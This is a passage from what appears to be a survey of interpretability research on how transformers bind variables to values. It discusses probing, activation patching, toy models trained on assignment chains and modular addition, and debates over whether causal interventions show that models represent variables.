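| A=1+B, B=2 | B | 100 | 100 |
| | A | 35.8 | 100 |
| A=1+B, B=2+3 | B | 50.5 | 100 |
| | A | 17.9 | 100 |
| A=1+B, B=2+3, C=4+5 | C (not needed) | 43.7 | 23.7 |

The probe could recover a directly assigned value as soon as the model had read it, but it could reliably recover values that needed a calculation only during the working. The pattern for needed values was similar in the eight other models. For A in the second problem, the probe's accuracy before the working was exactly 17.8% in five of the nine models, which suggests that it had found nothing about A and was guessing the most common answer.

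The probe's 100% for B=2 is weak evidence of binding. The probe first succeeded at what appears to be the token "2", where it only has to recognise the digit. It would do equally well if the model had never connected that digit with B. The results for A are more informative, because A's value doesn't appear in the text of the problem.

Patching gave similar results. In the second problem, Kudo and colleagues replaced the activations of Qwen2.5-7B in blocks of one equation by four layers. Replacing blocks in the problem statement had little effect on the final answer, while replacing blocks in the working often changed it to the alternate's. When the model was about to write the 5 in "A=1+5", its output depended on "B=5", the equation it had just written, and not on the earlier "B=2+3". The model seems to read B from that line instead of calculating it again, using the written text much as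 a conventional computer uses memory.

Davies and colleagues didn't let LLaMA-13B write out intermediate steps, so the closest comparison is a version in which Qwen2.5-7B had to answer immediately. Its accuracy on the second problem fell from 100% to 77.8%, and no probe for either variable exceeded 90% accuracy at any position. The model can evidently find B and use it without writing anything down, but less reliably. Unlike "x=52, y=21, x+y=", these problems also required the model to calculate B first. Since every reference to another variable involved an addition or subtraction, the study doesn't show when a model follows a plain chain such as z=q, q=b, b=8.

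For such chains, Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, predict that during training a model's attention will link z to its immediate neighbour, q, before it links z directly to the 8. They argue that frequent surface patterns dominate early training, and that the link to a neighbour then produces a stronger learning signal than the link to a particular value. In a small transformer they trained on synthetic code, attention was at first fixed on symbols such as "=" and ";", and moved to the variables in the calculation as accuracy rose. This fits the first part of their argument, but it doesn't show that links between names come before links to values.

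## Small transformers trained to bind variables

Researchers can more easily see how a transformer follows a chain such as z=q, q=b, b=8 in a small model trained only on that task. If they train the model themselves, they know everything in its training data, so they can check whether it learned a rule or memorised answers. They can also save copies during training to see what it learned first, and retrain it from another starting point to see whether the result holds. However, large pretrained models learn from far more varied text and may develop a different mechanism.

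### A model that only reads assignments

Wu and colleagues trained a model of this kind on 450,000 short programs. Each program had 16 assignments and a last line, such as "#z:", that queried the value of a variable. Variables were single letters and values were single digits. Each new assignment had a 30% chance of setting its variable to a digit, and otherwise usually copied the value of an earlier variable. The queried variable was one to four assignments away from its digit, with equal numbers of programs at each distance.

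The remaining lines are distractors. A program in which z gets the value 8 through b=8, q=b and z=q might also contain k=q, which branches off, and a separate chain that starts from 3. In early trials with fewer distractors or shorter chains, models could answer without binding, for example by giving the number from the longest chain. Wu and colleagues therefore made the probability that a new line extended a chain proportional to the cube of the chain's length, so a chain of three assignments was 27 times as likely to grow as a chain of one.

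The model has 12 layers with eight heads each and 37.8 million parameters, about one 340th as many as LLaMA-13B. It learned in three phases:

| Training steps | Accuracy | How the model answers |
|---|---|---|
| up to 800 | about 12% | with a digit, but no method for choosing it |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | rises to about 56% | mostly with a digit from the first two lines |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | rises to over 99.9% | by following the chain, with one exception |

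In the middle phase, the model did better on long chains, whose digits tend to appear near the top of the program, than on variables assigned a digit directly. Long chains should have been harder if the model had been following them.

The three phases appeared in all six runs from different starting points. Wu and colleagues also left 10% of the possible combinations of variable and digit out of a model's training data. The model did about as well on programs that contained those combinations, so memorised assignments can't explain the final accuracy.

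### Following one chain through the layers

For each program, Wu and colleagues made an alternate version that differed only in the digit at the root of the queried chain, such as b=3 instead of b=8. They patched the residual stream at one position and layer at a time and counted how often the model answered with the new digit, which amounts to testing each location for value dependence.

In the program with b=8, q=b and z=q, patching had an effect at the 8, at the b in q=b, at the q in z=q, and at the z and the colon in the last line. The 8 moves forward from one right-hand side to the next. Patching single heads showed that head 5 in layer 6 matters most for the first step, and head 7 in layer 7 contributes some. The second and third steps depend mainly on three heads, one each in layers 7, 8 and 9. Three heads in layer 11 then move the digit to the colon, where the model answers. The head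 in layer 8 is used in both the second and third steps, so the model probably represents the value in a similar form at each.

The model does much of its computation at the assignments, whereas a person would probably start at z and work backwards. This computation cannot depend on the question, because the question comes last and each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The model presumably passes digits along the distractor chains as well.

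In the same study, Wu and colleagues trained probes at the end of each line to recover the values of all variables so far. The best probe got 31% of the assigned values right and the complete set right in only 9% of cases. They suggest that the model tracks only the bindings it needs, but those can't be identified until the last line. The probes would also do poorly if the model kept each value at its own assignment and never collected them in one place.

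The trace is less complete for longer chains. With four assignments, patching had no effect after the second right-hand side, although the model still answered correctly. The value may take several routes at once, in which case changing it at one position wouldn't be enough to change the answer.

The model also stayed accurate on chains of up to 13 assignments when the digit was below the second line. It has only 12 layers, so it can't have carried the digit one assignment per layer. If each position copied from one that had already skipped ahead, the distance could double with every layer, and four layers would cover 16 assignments. The test may also be easier than it sounds, because if these programs had the usual 16 assignments, a chain of 13 left only three other lines and so few wrong digits to choose from.

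### The shortcut that survived

The exception in the final model is programs that have the correct digit on the first line and two or more assignments in the chain. The model sends that digit directly to the final colon in layer 1, without following the chain. This shortcut appeared in the middle phase of training. At the end of training, patching the colon just after layer 1 still changed the answer in over 80% of these programs. A similar shortcut for the second line faded.

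The main test set couldn't reveal this, because its programs were the same length as the training programs and the shortcut worked on them. Wu and colleagues then tried programs of 2 to 25 lines. Accuracy stayed high if the digit was on the second line or later, but if it was on the first line, accuracy fell sharply in programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. The 99.9% accuracy therefore came from two mechanisms, only one of which generalises to other lengths.

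Value dependence doesn't distinguish the shortcut from the chain either, because changing the first digit changes the answer whether the model copied it through the shortcut or carried it along the chain. A better check would change the first digit in a program where it belongs to a distractor, so the correct answer stays the same.

The general mechanism could in principle have learned to handle first-line digits too. Perhaps it didn't because the shortcut already got those programs right, which left little error to learn from. Zhao and Du describe a related effect within a single attention head. The head gives each earlier token a score, s, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If one symbol, such as "=", dominates, the training signal for the score of the right variable is roughly proportional to

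$$A_{\text{variable}} \approx e^{-(s_{\text{symbol}} - s_{\text{variable}})}$$

When the scores differ by 5, the variable gets a weight of about 0.7%, and the signal shrinks in proportion. In the small transformer, either masking the gradients from such symbols or removing the symbols from the data made the model learn to use variables sooner. Adding noise to the gradients from variables made it learn to use them later. These results support the idea that frequent patterns compete with binding during training, but nobody has shown that this is why the first-line shortcut persisted.

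### Names and digits in separate parts of the stream

A model that binds b to 8 must keep some record of b with the 8. Wu and colleagues looked for this record at the right-hand side of assignments, in the residual stream entering layer 6. They trained one classifier to predict the digit there and another to predict the variable on the left. The digit classifier used only 10 dimensions and the variable classifier only 26, matching the numbers of digits and letters.

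They then swapped only those dimensions between an original and an alternate program. Swapping the digit dimensions produced the expected answer in 92.17% of cases, and swapping the name dimensions did so in 87.08%. They had excluded programs with the answer on the first line from the search for these dimensions, so the shortcut can't account for them.

An ordinary test of value dependence would not have shown this. Replacing the whole residual stream at the 8 in b=8 replaces both the digit and the record of b, and replacing the output of a head that only delivers numbers does not affect the name. Here the name and the digit can change independently, which is good evidence that the small model keeps a separate representation of the variable and does more than copy a number to the right place.

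### Assigning and adding

The programs contain no arithmetic, so they can't show what happens to a value after the model has found it. Exoo and colleagues combined lookup with addition modulo 59 in an even smaller transformer. It has two layers, each with one attention head, and only the second layer has an MLP. The prompts use 12 variables.

Take c=1, f=17, a=42 and the question f+19, whose answer is 36. The model receives this as "c 1 f 17 a 42 + f 19 =" and processes it as follows:

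1. In layer 1, each assigned number reads from the token just before it. The 17 now carries a copy of the name f as a tag.
2. In the same layer, the final "=" reads from the two operands and picks up f and 19.
3. In layer 2, the "=" reads from the number whose tag matches f, which is 17, and also from the 19 in the question.
4. The MLP receives the sum of two vectors, one for 17 and one for 19, and produces 36.

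The lookup is a variant of an induction head, a common mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of a token and copies what came after it. Exoo and colleagues put random padding between the assignments so the model couldn't rely on fixed positions.

They also kept certain variables out of one of the two operand positions in training, so the training data might include 14+b but never b+14. The model got 99.6% of these unseen orders right, close to its 99.4% on sums whose pair of numbers had never appeared in training in any form. Models learned to add unseen pairs of plain numbers only if training covered at least about a quarter of all possible pairs. They handled sums of two variables only if such sums were at least a fifth as common in training as sums of plain numbers.

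### How one MLP adds both kinds of operand

The MLP adds by treating numbers as angles on a circle, which suits addition modulo 59. Before its nonlinear step, a neuron's input has almost exactly the form

$$h_k(n,m) = \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k n}{59} + \alpha_k\right) + \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k m}{59} + \beta_k\right)$$

Here n and m are the operands, k sets how many times the numbers go round the circle, and α and β are fixed shifts. Squaring this expression gives, among other terms, a cosine that depends only on n+m. Adding up many such neurons with different values of k reinforces the right answer and cancels most of the wrong ones. In the simplified version that Exoo and colleagues analyse mathematically, 3+4 gives the answer 7 a score of 2, the answers 6 and 8 (the doubles of 3 and 4) a score of 1, and every other answer a score of 0.

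To test the adder alone, they left out the attention patterns and gave the MLP the vectors for every possible pair of numbers. It got all but about two of the 3,481 pairs right (99.94%). Probes could predict the model's output from activations after the MLP, but not from those before it.

They then compared the activations just before the MLP for prompts that present the same sum in different ways. For example, one prompt might contain b+b′, with b set to 3 and b′ set to 4, and the other simply 3+4. The activations were very similar for such pairs and much less similar for pairs with different sums. The adder seems to receive the same input whether or not the numbers came through variables.

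Exoo and colleagues' comparison keeps the operation fixed and changes how the value arrives. Operation invariance is a complementary test that keeps the value fixed and changes what the model does with it. If a model passes both tests, any lookup can supply a value to any operation. A model could also pass one and fail the other, for example by using the same adder for numbers and variables but a different lookup for subtraction. Exoo and colleagues' model never learned to subtract, so operation invariance can't be tested on it.

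Exoo and colleagues compared activations here but did not patch them, and small differences between similar vectors can matter. A direct test would insert the MLP input from the b+b′ prompt into the 3+4 prompt and check whether the answer stays at 7. It probably would, because that input also closely matches the plain sum of the vectors for 3 and 4, which the isolated adder handles correctly.

The model first learned to add plain numbers, within about 5,000 steps. Between steps 5,300 and 5,400, its accuracy on sums with variables jumped as the lookup formed. It still failed completely on sums with b in the operand position where b had not appeared during training. The "=" read less strongly from b than from other variables, and this difference disappeared only between steps 14,500 and 16,000. The lookup therefore depended partly on how well the model had learned to handle each name, rather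 than working as one rule for every name from the start.

All of this analysis comes from one training run. Exoo and colleagues also report accuracy curves for a second run. These show the same two jumps at different times, but the variable that lagged in that run was k as the first operand. They say the attention patterns recur across starting points, and they expect the other findings to hold too.

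### One head for both operands, or separate heads

With only one head in layer 2, this model has to fetch both operands through the same component. Patching that head's output at the "=" from a prompt with f=20 should change the answer from 36 to 39, so the head passes value dependence. If the alternate prompt also contains f+30, the patch carries over both 20 and 30, and the answer should be 50 instead of 39. So the head would fail the stricter variant of the test, which changes both operands, even though the model clearly looks up f. Whether any component carries one variable alone depends partly on how many heads the model has.

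A model with more heads can keep the operands separate. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (Altabaa, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a two-layer transformer with 16 heads per layer on systems of equations modulo 23. A problem might set x₇ to 20 and x₄₂ to 2, then define x₂₃ as x₇+x₄₂ and use x₂₃ in further equations. The model runs the same two layers repeatedly, and each pass solves the equations whose operands are already known.

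For an equation that adds three variables, the heads in both layers are grouped by variable. In the first layer, heads 4 and 8 copy the name of the first variable to the end of the equation, heads 5 and 12 copy the second, and four others copy the third. The second-layer heads use these names to find where each variable got its value and copy that value over. An MLP then adds the three values using the same kind of circular representation that Exoo and colleagues found. Patching one variable's heads with activations from a problem where that variable has a different value should change only its contribution, so a mask over whole heads could pass even the stricter test here.

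Altabaa and colleagues built much of this separation into the model, however. After each pass, it has to reduce every position to four labels, which it then converts back into vectors and adds up:

$$E = E_{\text{syntax}} + E_{\text{variable}} + E_{\text{operation}} + E_{\text{value}}$$

Training also rewarded the right value for each variable at each pass, not only the right final answer. Wu and colleagues found separate parts for names and values in a model whose design did not require them, so their result is more informative about ordinary transformers. But the extra structure in Altabaa and colleagues' model did help with larger problems. After training on problems with up to 32 variables, the full version still solved nearly all problems with 128. A standard transformer that wrote out its steps did well up to 32 variables but failed on most problems with slightly more than 40.

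### Symbols that never receive a value

In all of these tasks, a variable eventually leads to a number, and each number means the same thing in every prompt. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) trains a four-layer transformer on symbols without fixed meanings. The model reads statements such as "kc=f", which means that combining k with c gives f. The statements come from finite groups, sets in which an operation combines any two elements into an element of the same set, as addition modulo 4 does. Each sequence assigns the elements to 16 symbols at random, so k might stand for zero in one sequence and three in the next.

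If the statement being completed has already appeared in the sequence, a single head copies its answer. Patching that head from a sequence with the statement into one without it raised the probability of the right answer by 0.91 on average, and no other head raised it by more than 0.08. The head also uses "ck=f" to answer "kc=", although this gives the wrong answer in some groups, where the order matters. When Todd and colleagues inserted the false statement "kc=j" next to the true one, the head raised the scores of both f and j.

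The model can also answer when the sequence contains no answer to copy. If a group has only the elements a, b and e, and the sequence contains "aa=b" and "ae=a", then "ab=" must be followed by e, because combining a with different elements must give different results. The model got 97% of such problems right with 50 statements in the sequence, but only 60% of those in which it had to chain several statements together.

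Todd and colleagues found no circular representation of numbers in this model, presumably because a symbol whose role changes in every sequence can't have a fixed angle. In "x=52, y=21, x+y=", the meanings of x and y change from prompt to prompt, but 52 always means the same number. A pretrained model could therefore look up x with a mechanism like this model's and do the addition with a circular representation.

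### From small models to pretrained ones

The small models show that ordinary training can produce variable binding in a transformer with no built-in memory. They also suggest why Llama-3-8B could add plain numbers but not variables once Mamidanna and colleagues had restricted how it passes information between positions. In Exoo and colleagues' model, information about each name must move to the number next to it before the final token can find the right number. This could not happen in the restricted Llama-3-8B, where only the final token could read from other positions. The same explanation would cover the restricted model's failure on word problems without variables, if numbers there also need some record of what they belong to.

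There is some direct evidence of specialised heads in larger models. Zhao and Du looked for heads that attend from the place where a program uses a variable to the place where it defines it. They then disabled the eight strongest and asked the model to fill in a missing variable name. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Model and language | Intact | Eight binding heads disabled | Eight random heads disabled |
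|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Python | 33.5 | 26.5 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JavaScript | 30.4 | 27.1 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Python | 89.0 | 85.3 | 88.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, JavaScript | 86.1 | 82.1 | 86.2 |

In every row, removing the binding heads lowers accuracy more than removing random heads, but the models still keep most of their accuracy. Other heads may do the same job, or the models may often be able to infer the name from the surrounding code.

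Zhao and Du also compared training checkpoints of the pretrained model Pythia-1.4B. In chains of English sentences such as "The Alpha is the Bravo", its attention heads began linking each name to the one before it early in training. In code, the links formed later and stayed weaker, which Zhao and Du attribute partly to the small share of code in the training text. These results come from attention patterns, which don't show what the heads copy.

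*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* studies models trained on Python code with most of their weights set to zero, a setting between toy tasks and ordinary pretraining. The sparsity makes it possible to trace small circuits for single tasks. One such circuit closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. An early MLP produces one signal for where a quotation mark is and another for which kind it is. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first signal to select where to read and copies the second. Tags and values play the same two roles in Exoo and colleagues' model, although closing a string doesn't involve variables.

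The details are much less likely to carry over, because they depend on the training data. The lookup by name in "Assign and Add" is partly a result of the random padding, whereas pretrained models often retrieve items by their position in a list. Wu and colleagues got a general mechanism only after they made the distractors hard enough that simpler strategies failed, and even then a shortcut remained. Nobody designs a large model's training text this carefully, and nearby words may make most of the assignments in it easy to resolve.

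Researchers do not need a model's training data to test it under conditions where a shortcut fails. For a pretrained model, they could place the same assignments at different positions in a longer prompt, add distractors, and repeat the value dependence and operation invariance tests at each position.

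## Whether passing the tests shows that a model represents variables

Davies and colleagues describe the ten components they found in LLaMA-13B as variable binding circuitry. Getting from their test results to the claim that the model represents variables takes an argument like this one:

1. Patching the components from a prompt with another value of x changes the answer to match.
2. Patching them from a prompt with another operation leaves the answer as it was.
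3. So the components carry the value of x, and not the operation or the result.
4. The model uses them in this way in ordinary runs, when nobody patches anything.
5. A value carried in a form that several operations can use is a represented value of a variable.
6. So the model represents variables.

The first two steps of the argument are the test results, which held on more than 80% of prompts. The rest is interpretation, so a reader can accept the results and still reject the conclusion.

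### How much of x the components carry

According to step 3, the components hold the value of x, but Davies and colleagues scored only the first digit of each answer. A patch that transferred only the tens digit of x would therefore pass unless the wrong units digit changed the carry.

If the units digits are evenly spread and the answers have two digits, that would happen on about 33% of prompts, so such a patch would score about 67%. The components scored 84%. If the sample was 45 prompts, as seems likely, a patch with a true success rate of 67% would score that high in only about one in a hundred samples, so the components probably carry more than the tens digit.

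The components need not carry the exact value of x. If the patch delivered 35, 36, 37, 38 or 39 equally often when the alternate prompt set x to 37, it would still get the first digit right on about 88% of prompts. The results therefore support a weaker version of step 3, that the components carry at least the approximate size of x. An approximate size would be useful to a model that adds with rough heuristics. For example, Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that favour answers within a certain range.

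### Sufficient or necessary

Step 4 is about what the model does in ordinary runs, and a patched run is not an ordinary one. The patches show that changing the ten components is usually sufficient to change the answer. They don't show that the components are necessary, which would mean that the model fails without them. Testing for both gives four possible outcomes:

| Does patching x change the answer to match? | Does the model fail without the components? | Likely reading |
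|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | the model depends on them for the value of x |
| yes | no | they can supply x, but so can other components |
| no | yes | they do something else the task needs, such as locating x |
| no | no | they play little part, or others take over |

The 2023 experiment can't distinguish the first two rows, because it included no removal test.

A patch can also create a state that no ordinary prompt would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc, although both coordinates came from natural activations. Grant and colleagues also found unnatural activations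 in practice, for example when they replicated the patches that Feng and Steinhardt used to study binding IDs.

Whether this matters depends on the claim. If a patch adds an unnatural part v to the activation h, and the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, then v is harmless to that layer's output whenever

$$W(h+v) = Wh$$

The unnatural part of a patch is harmful when it activates a route through the network that ordinary prompts never use. The patch can then produce the predicted answer, and the researcher credits the model with a mechanism it doesn't normally use.

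The mask in LLaMA-13B also mixes activations from two prompts. But the prompts in a value dependence pair differ only in x, so the patched state is unnatural only to the extent that unpatched components still bring in the old value. The search selected MLP 27, which suggests that some do.

### Right answers by the wrong route

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted unused routes in four pretrained models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters to find out how often interventions succeed through such routes. Each route consisted of extra units that stay inactive until their input exceeds a threshold. Liu and Chen set the threshold above the highest value that any of their ordinary prompts produced, so the models' normal answers didn't change. After a successful intervention, they could switch the units off to tell whether the success had depended on them.

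They tested several kinds of intervention, including distributed alignment search, which learns what direction in the activations to swap. In one task, the model had to continue a sentence such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". When they trained the search on models with the more visible kinds of planted route, 81% to 100% of its successes on this task came mainly through those routes. So an optimised method will readily use an abnormal route if one is available.

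Measuring how far a patched activation lies from natural ones didn't expose the problem. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures did worse than guessing at picking out the false successes. Liu and Chen's own measure did better by looking further downstream. They reran the patched model while keeping each later neuron within the range it shows on ordinary prompts with the same answer, and calculated

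$$\mathrm{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{sign}(D)\,(D - D_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\text{typical size of } D}$$

D is the difference between the model's scores for the two possible answers. If D is normally about 4, and a patch gives a D of 3 that falls to 1 under the restriction, the measure is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5, so abnormal activity contributed half the normal value of D. The measure is much less reliable when each neuron on the route stays within its usual range but their combination is unusual.

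The results were more reassuring in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of the search's successes on a grammar task seemed to depend on abnormal activity when Liu and Chen barred it from using the directions that carry the genuine signal.

A mask over whole components has much less freedom than a search over directions, but it is also trained to change the answer. The best evidence in its favour is that the mask from LLaMA-13B also worked on multiplication. If training had found an accidental way to turn one sum or difference into another, it would have little reason to work on products. However, this only shows that the components deliver something later layers can use, and that they do so before any operation takes place. A route the model doesn't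 normally use could put 32 into the shared stream and would work for multiplication too, so a removal test is still needed.

### Heads that made the answers worse

A removal test by Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, shows how badly a plausible choice of heads can go wrong. The prompts name two people and the cities they live in, then ask where one of them lives. In three models with about a billion active parameters, Xu selected the five heads that, at the end of the prompt, attended most selectively to the right city. Xu then removed their specific contribution by replacing each head's output with its average over many prompts. The table gives the accuracy of the intact models in per cent and the changes in percentage points:

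| Model | Intact | Five selected heads removed | Five random heads from the same layers removed | Previous-token heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 49.0 | +37.4 | −7.6 | −5.8 |
| OLMo 1B | 79.0 | −26.6 | +6.0 | −32.0 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 91.0 | −9.2 | about −6 | −37.6 |

In Pythia 1B, removing any one of the five heads that seemed to look up the answer raised accuracy by 13 to 23 points. Pythia's accuracy was low to begin with partly because, on some prompts, it scored another word above both cities. But removing the five heads also widened the gap between its scores for the right and wrong city, so the gain did not come only from fewer answers that named neither city.

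Xu attributes this result to a side effect. Four of the five heads attend mainly to the first token of the prompt, whatever it is, and the information they carry from it seems to interfere with the task. After excluding heads of this kind, Xu found five others whose removal lowered Pythia's accuracy by 16.2 points. The same rule failed in OLMo 1B. It excluded the useful heads too, and removing the heads chosen instead made almost no difference. It therefore seems necessary to remove heads one at a time and check the results.

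The value dependence search selects a head only if patching it changes the answer, so attending to the right token is not enough. But the search could still select a head that makes the model less accurate. The five heads in Pythia gave the right city only 1.2 to 1.4 times as much attention as the wrong one. An arithmetic head with similar attention would carry a mixture of 52 and 21. Patching in a new x could then push the answer in the right direction, even if the model would subtract more accurately without the head. Nobody has reported whether any of the nine heads in LLaMA-13B reduces accuracy in this way.

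### Can any network match any algorithm?

A more general dispute concerns what it takes for a network to carry out an algorithm at all. According to the theory of causal abstraction, changing part of the network must have the same effect as changing the corresponding variable in the algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write this condition as

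$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is a change to the network, ω(i) is the matching change to the algorithm, and τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's. For example, i could patch in the ten components' activations from a prompt with x=32, while ω(i) sets x to 32 in a program that adds x and y. If y is 21, the network and the program should both give 53. Value dependence therefore tests instances of this equation.

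The equation is a stricter test when fewer kinds of translation are allowed. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without any limit on the translation, every network that solves a task matches every algorithm for that task. The proof's main assumptions are that every layer has different activations for different inputs, that for any given output each layer has some activation that produces it, and that the network is big enough to fit the algorithm. If the activations differ for every prompt, a complicated enough translation can compute x from them even if the network never does. The translation can then supply an activation that leads to whatever answer the algorithm requires.

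They also trained such translations. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", and the algorithm first worked out the order in which the names appear. With a flexible non-linear translation, language models with random weights matched this algorithm perfectly, although they couldn't do the task. With linear translations, how well a model matched the algorithm depended much more closely on how well it could do the task. The flexible translation also failed on test prompts with names that had not appeared in its training, which suggests that it had learned the training cases rather than a general procedure.

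An arithmetic example, adapted from a logic circuit that Geiger and colleagues discuss, shows why the choice of translation matters. In it, a network stores y and the finished sum s, but never x. Since x equals s−y, a translation can redescribe the network as storing x and y. Changing x from 52 to 32 then means lowering s by 20. The equation holds, but few people would say this network copies x and then adds.

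The method of Davies and colleagues doesn't allow this redescription. Their mask can only replace a component's output or leave it alone, and a mask that replaces the components holding s fails operation invariance. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues therefore doesn't make the result in LLaMA-13B trivial, but it is a reason to ask how much freedom the search had. Davies and colleagues don't report repeating the search on a copy of LLaMA-13B with random weights, which would be a useful control. The copy's answers would be arbitrary, but the search might still find a small mask that makes them follow x and ignore the operation.

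Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and still defend causal abstraction as an account of what it means to implement an algorithm. They argue that a claim that a system implements an algorithm may be true but explain very little. Good explanations also predict what a system will do in new cases. For instance, suppose a child can judge whether two shapes match, whether two faces match, and whether those two answers agree. If the child really uses this procedure, it should also work with arrows in place of faces, provided the child can tell up from down. If it doesn't, the original explanation was too general.

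They also say that Sutter and colleagues found the required translations strikingly hard to learn. This seems to overstate the difficulty. In the experiment with a small network, flexible translations were close to perfect for two of the three algorithms. They stayed near 50% only for the third, which copies the first input and then computes the answer directly. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the translation they used for it was too small.

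Both sides think that a match on the inputs used to find it is not enough to explain a network, and they differ mainly over whether to call such a match an implementation. Geiger and colleagues name desiderata-based masking as a method that might find a variable that exists only on a narrow range of inputs. In LLaMA-13B, the successes on held-out prompts and on multiplication are evidence against this worry. The worry still applies to changes in the variable names, the order of the assignments and the length of the numbers, because the experiment didn't vary them.

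### Correct bindings behind wrong answers

Step 5 depends on what it means to represent a value. Geiger and colleagues use three criteria from the philosophy of representation. A part of a system represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information for its task, and the part can misrepresent the thing. Value dependence gives evidence for the first two. In a patched run, the heads misrepresent x by delivering 32 when the prompt sets x to 52, but the experimenter caused that error. Prompts that LLaMA-13B gets wrong without patching would be better evidence. For example, if it answers "x=52, y=21, x-y=" with −31, the heads that normally carry 52 should be carrying 21.

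A study of such errors on another task clearly shows how the information in a model relates to its use. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave 16 models lists that paired eight nouns with eight action words. After 64 random tokens, the model had to name the action paired with one of the nouns. They trained a linear probe on the activations at the end of the prompt to see what it could recover when the model answered wrongly.

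Fourteen of the models made enough errors to analyse. On those errors, the probe found the right action about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight listed actions. The rate was 65% for OPT-1.3B and no better than guessing for the weakest models. If the probe's answer is random whenever the binding isn't readable, the binding was readable in about 22% of the errors.

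The probe detected more than which words had appeared. When Ravulapalli and colleagues kept the list the same and asked about a different noun, the probe's prediction tended to change to the action paired with that noun. It was right about 50% of the time in this test, and a probe whose predictions didn't depend on the question would again have scored 12.5%.

A model can therefore contain a binding that a probe can read but that doesn't determine the model's answer. If "representing" a value only requires that a probe can read it, a model that fails value dependence may still represent the value. If it also requires that the model use the value, as the criteria above do, a probe's success isn't enough, and patching gives more relevant evidence. A model might also use the right binding and still answer wrongly, because the binding raises the correct word's score but something else raises a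 wrong word's score more.

Ravulapalli and colleagues also tried to repair the errors. They moved the activations from the average pattern for the model's word towards the average for the probe's word whenever the two words differed. This raised accuracy in all eight models, by 17 points on average, and random changes of the same size repaired far fewer errors. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, however, even steering towards the correct word fixed only 18% of errors. The repairs show that the activations at that point can control the answer in most of the models, but not that the models had been using what the probe read, because steering inserts the answer in a form that later layers respond to.

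### One value or several partial features

The other part of step 5 is the idea that several operations can use a common form. What looks like one value may be several partial features. Sutter and colleagues cite Kantamneni and Tegmark's *Language models use trigonometry to do addition* (2025) among the evidence that models don't encode everything linearly. The small transformer of Exoo and colleagues also treats numbers as angles. Geiger and colleagues write that nobody has yet found a pretrained language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although some features need several dimensions. These views are compatible because a circle of angles lies in a flat plane, and swapping the activations in that plane swaps the number.

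A value can have parts. A computer has real variables even though it stores 52 as the binary digits 110100. It matters more whether every operation uses the same parts. Suppose one part of the components carries the last digit of x and another carries its approximate size. Addition might use both, while an estimate of the first digit of a product could use only the size. The components would still pass the operation invariance test, because the patch replaces both parts of 52 with identical ones.

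Patching one part at a time would distinguish these possibilities. If only the last digit comes from a prompt with x=37, x should become a number near 52 that ends in 7, either 47 or 57. With y=21, the answer should then be 68 or 78 for addition and 26 or 36 for subtraction. If the patch changed the addition answers in this way but not the subtraction answers, the two operations would not share a common form of the value. The whole-component mask can't separate these parts, so it shows only that the same heads are used for several operations.

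### From a value to a variable

Even if the ten components carry a usable representation of 52, step 6 doesn't follow. A value can reach the final token without anything in the model standing for x in general. A variable keeps its identity when its place in the expression or its value changes, and a program can use it as often as needed. The value dependence test changes the value only between prompts, and the value always has the same role.

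The table lists patches that would test the model further. The fourth column gives the predicted answer if the components supply whatever value x currently has, and the last column gives the predicted answer if they do something narrower.

| What changes | Original prompt | Alternate prompt | Current value of x | Something narrower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x's place in the expression | x=52, y=21, x+y= | x=52, y=21, y+x= | 73 | 42, if they supply the first operand |
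| x gets a second value | x=52, y=21, x+y= | x=52, x=34, y=21, x+y= | 55 | 73, if they keep the first value |
| x occurs twice | x=52, y=21, x+x= | x=32, y=21, x+x= | 64 | 84, if they supply one operand only |

An answer of 42 in the first row wouldn't rule out variable binding. It would suggest that the components act as a slot for the first operand, which an earlier lookup fills with the value of x or y as required. Anyone looking for a representation of x itself would then have to study the lookup. That lookup might retrieve values by position, as in the experiments on boxes, so a model could fill the slot correctly without relying much on the name.

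Renaming is a separate requirement. *Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) lists renaming variables without collision as a requirement of logical reasoning. Swapping the two names in "x=52, y=21, x-y=" gives "y=52, x=21, y-x=", and the answer should still be 31. Changing only x to y would assign both numbers to y and turn the expression into y−y. A model that represents variables has to distinguish these cases, and it should use the same mechanism for names it has rarely seen as variables.

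Two experiments provide some evidence that models represent names and values separately. One swapped name dimensions in the small transformer of Wu and colleagues and the other exchanged binding IDs in LLaMA-30b, but neither involved arithmetic.

Reassignment looks harder, at least for small models. Ravulapalli and colleagues tried a version of their task in which a later instruction overwrites an earlier pairing. When models got these prompts wrong, the probe could recover the current pairing only about as well as guessing. Stating the overwriting rule in the prompt didn't help Pythia-1.4B, whose accuracy was 22% with the rule and 25% without it. So these models' ability to bind a word once doesn't seem to extend to binding it again.

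### Memory addresses and tensor products

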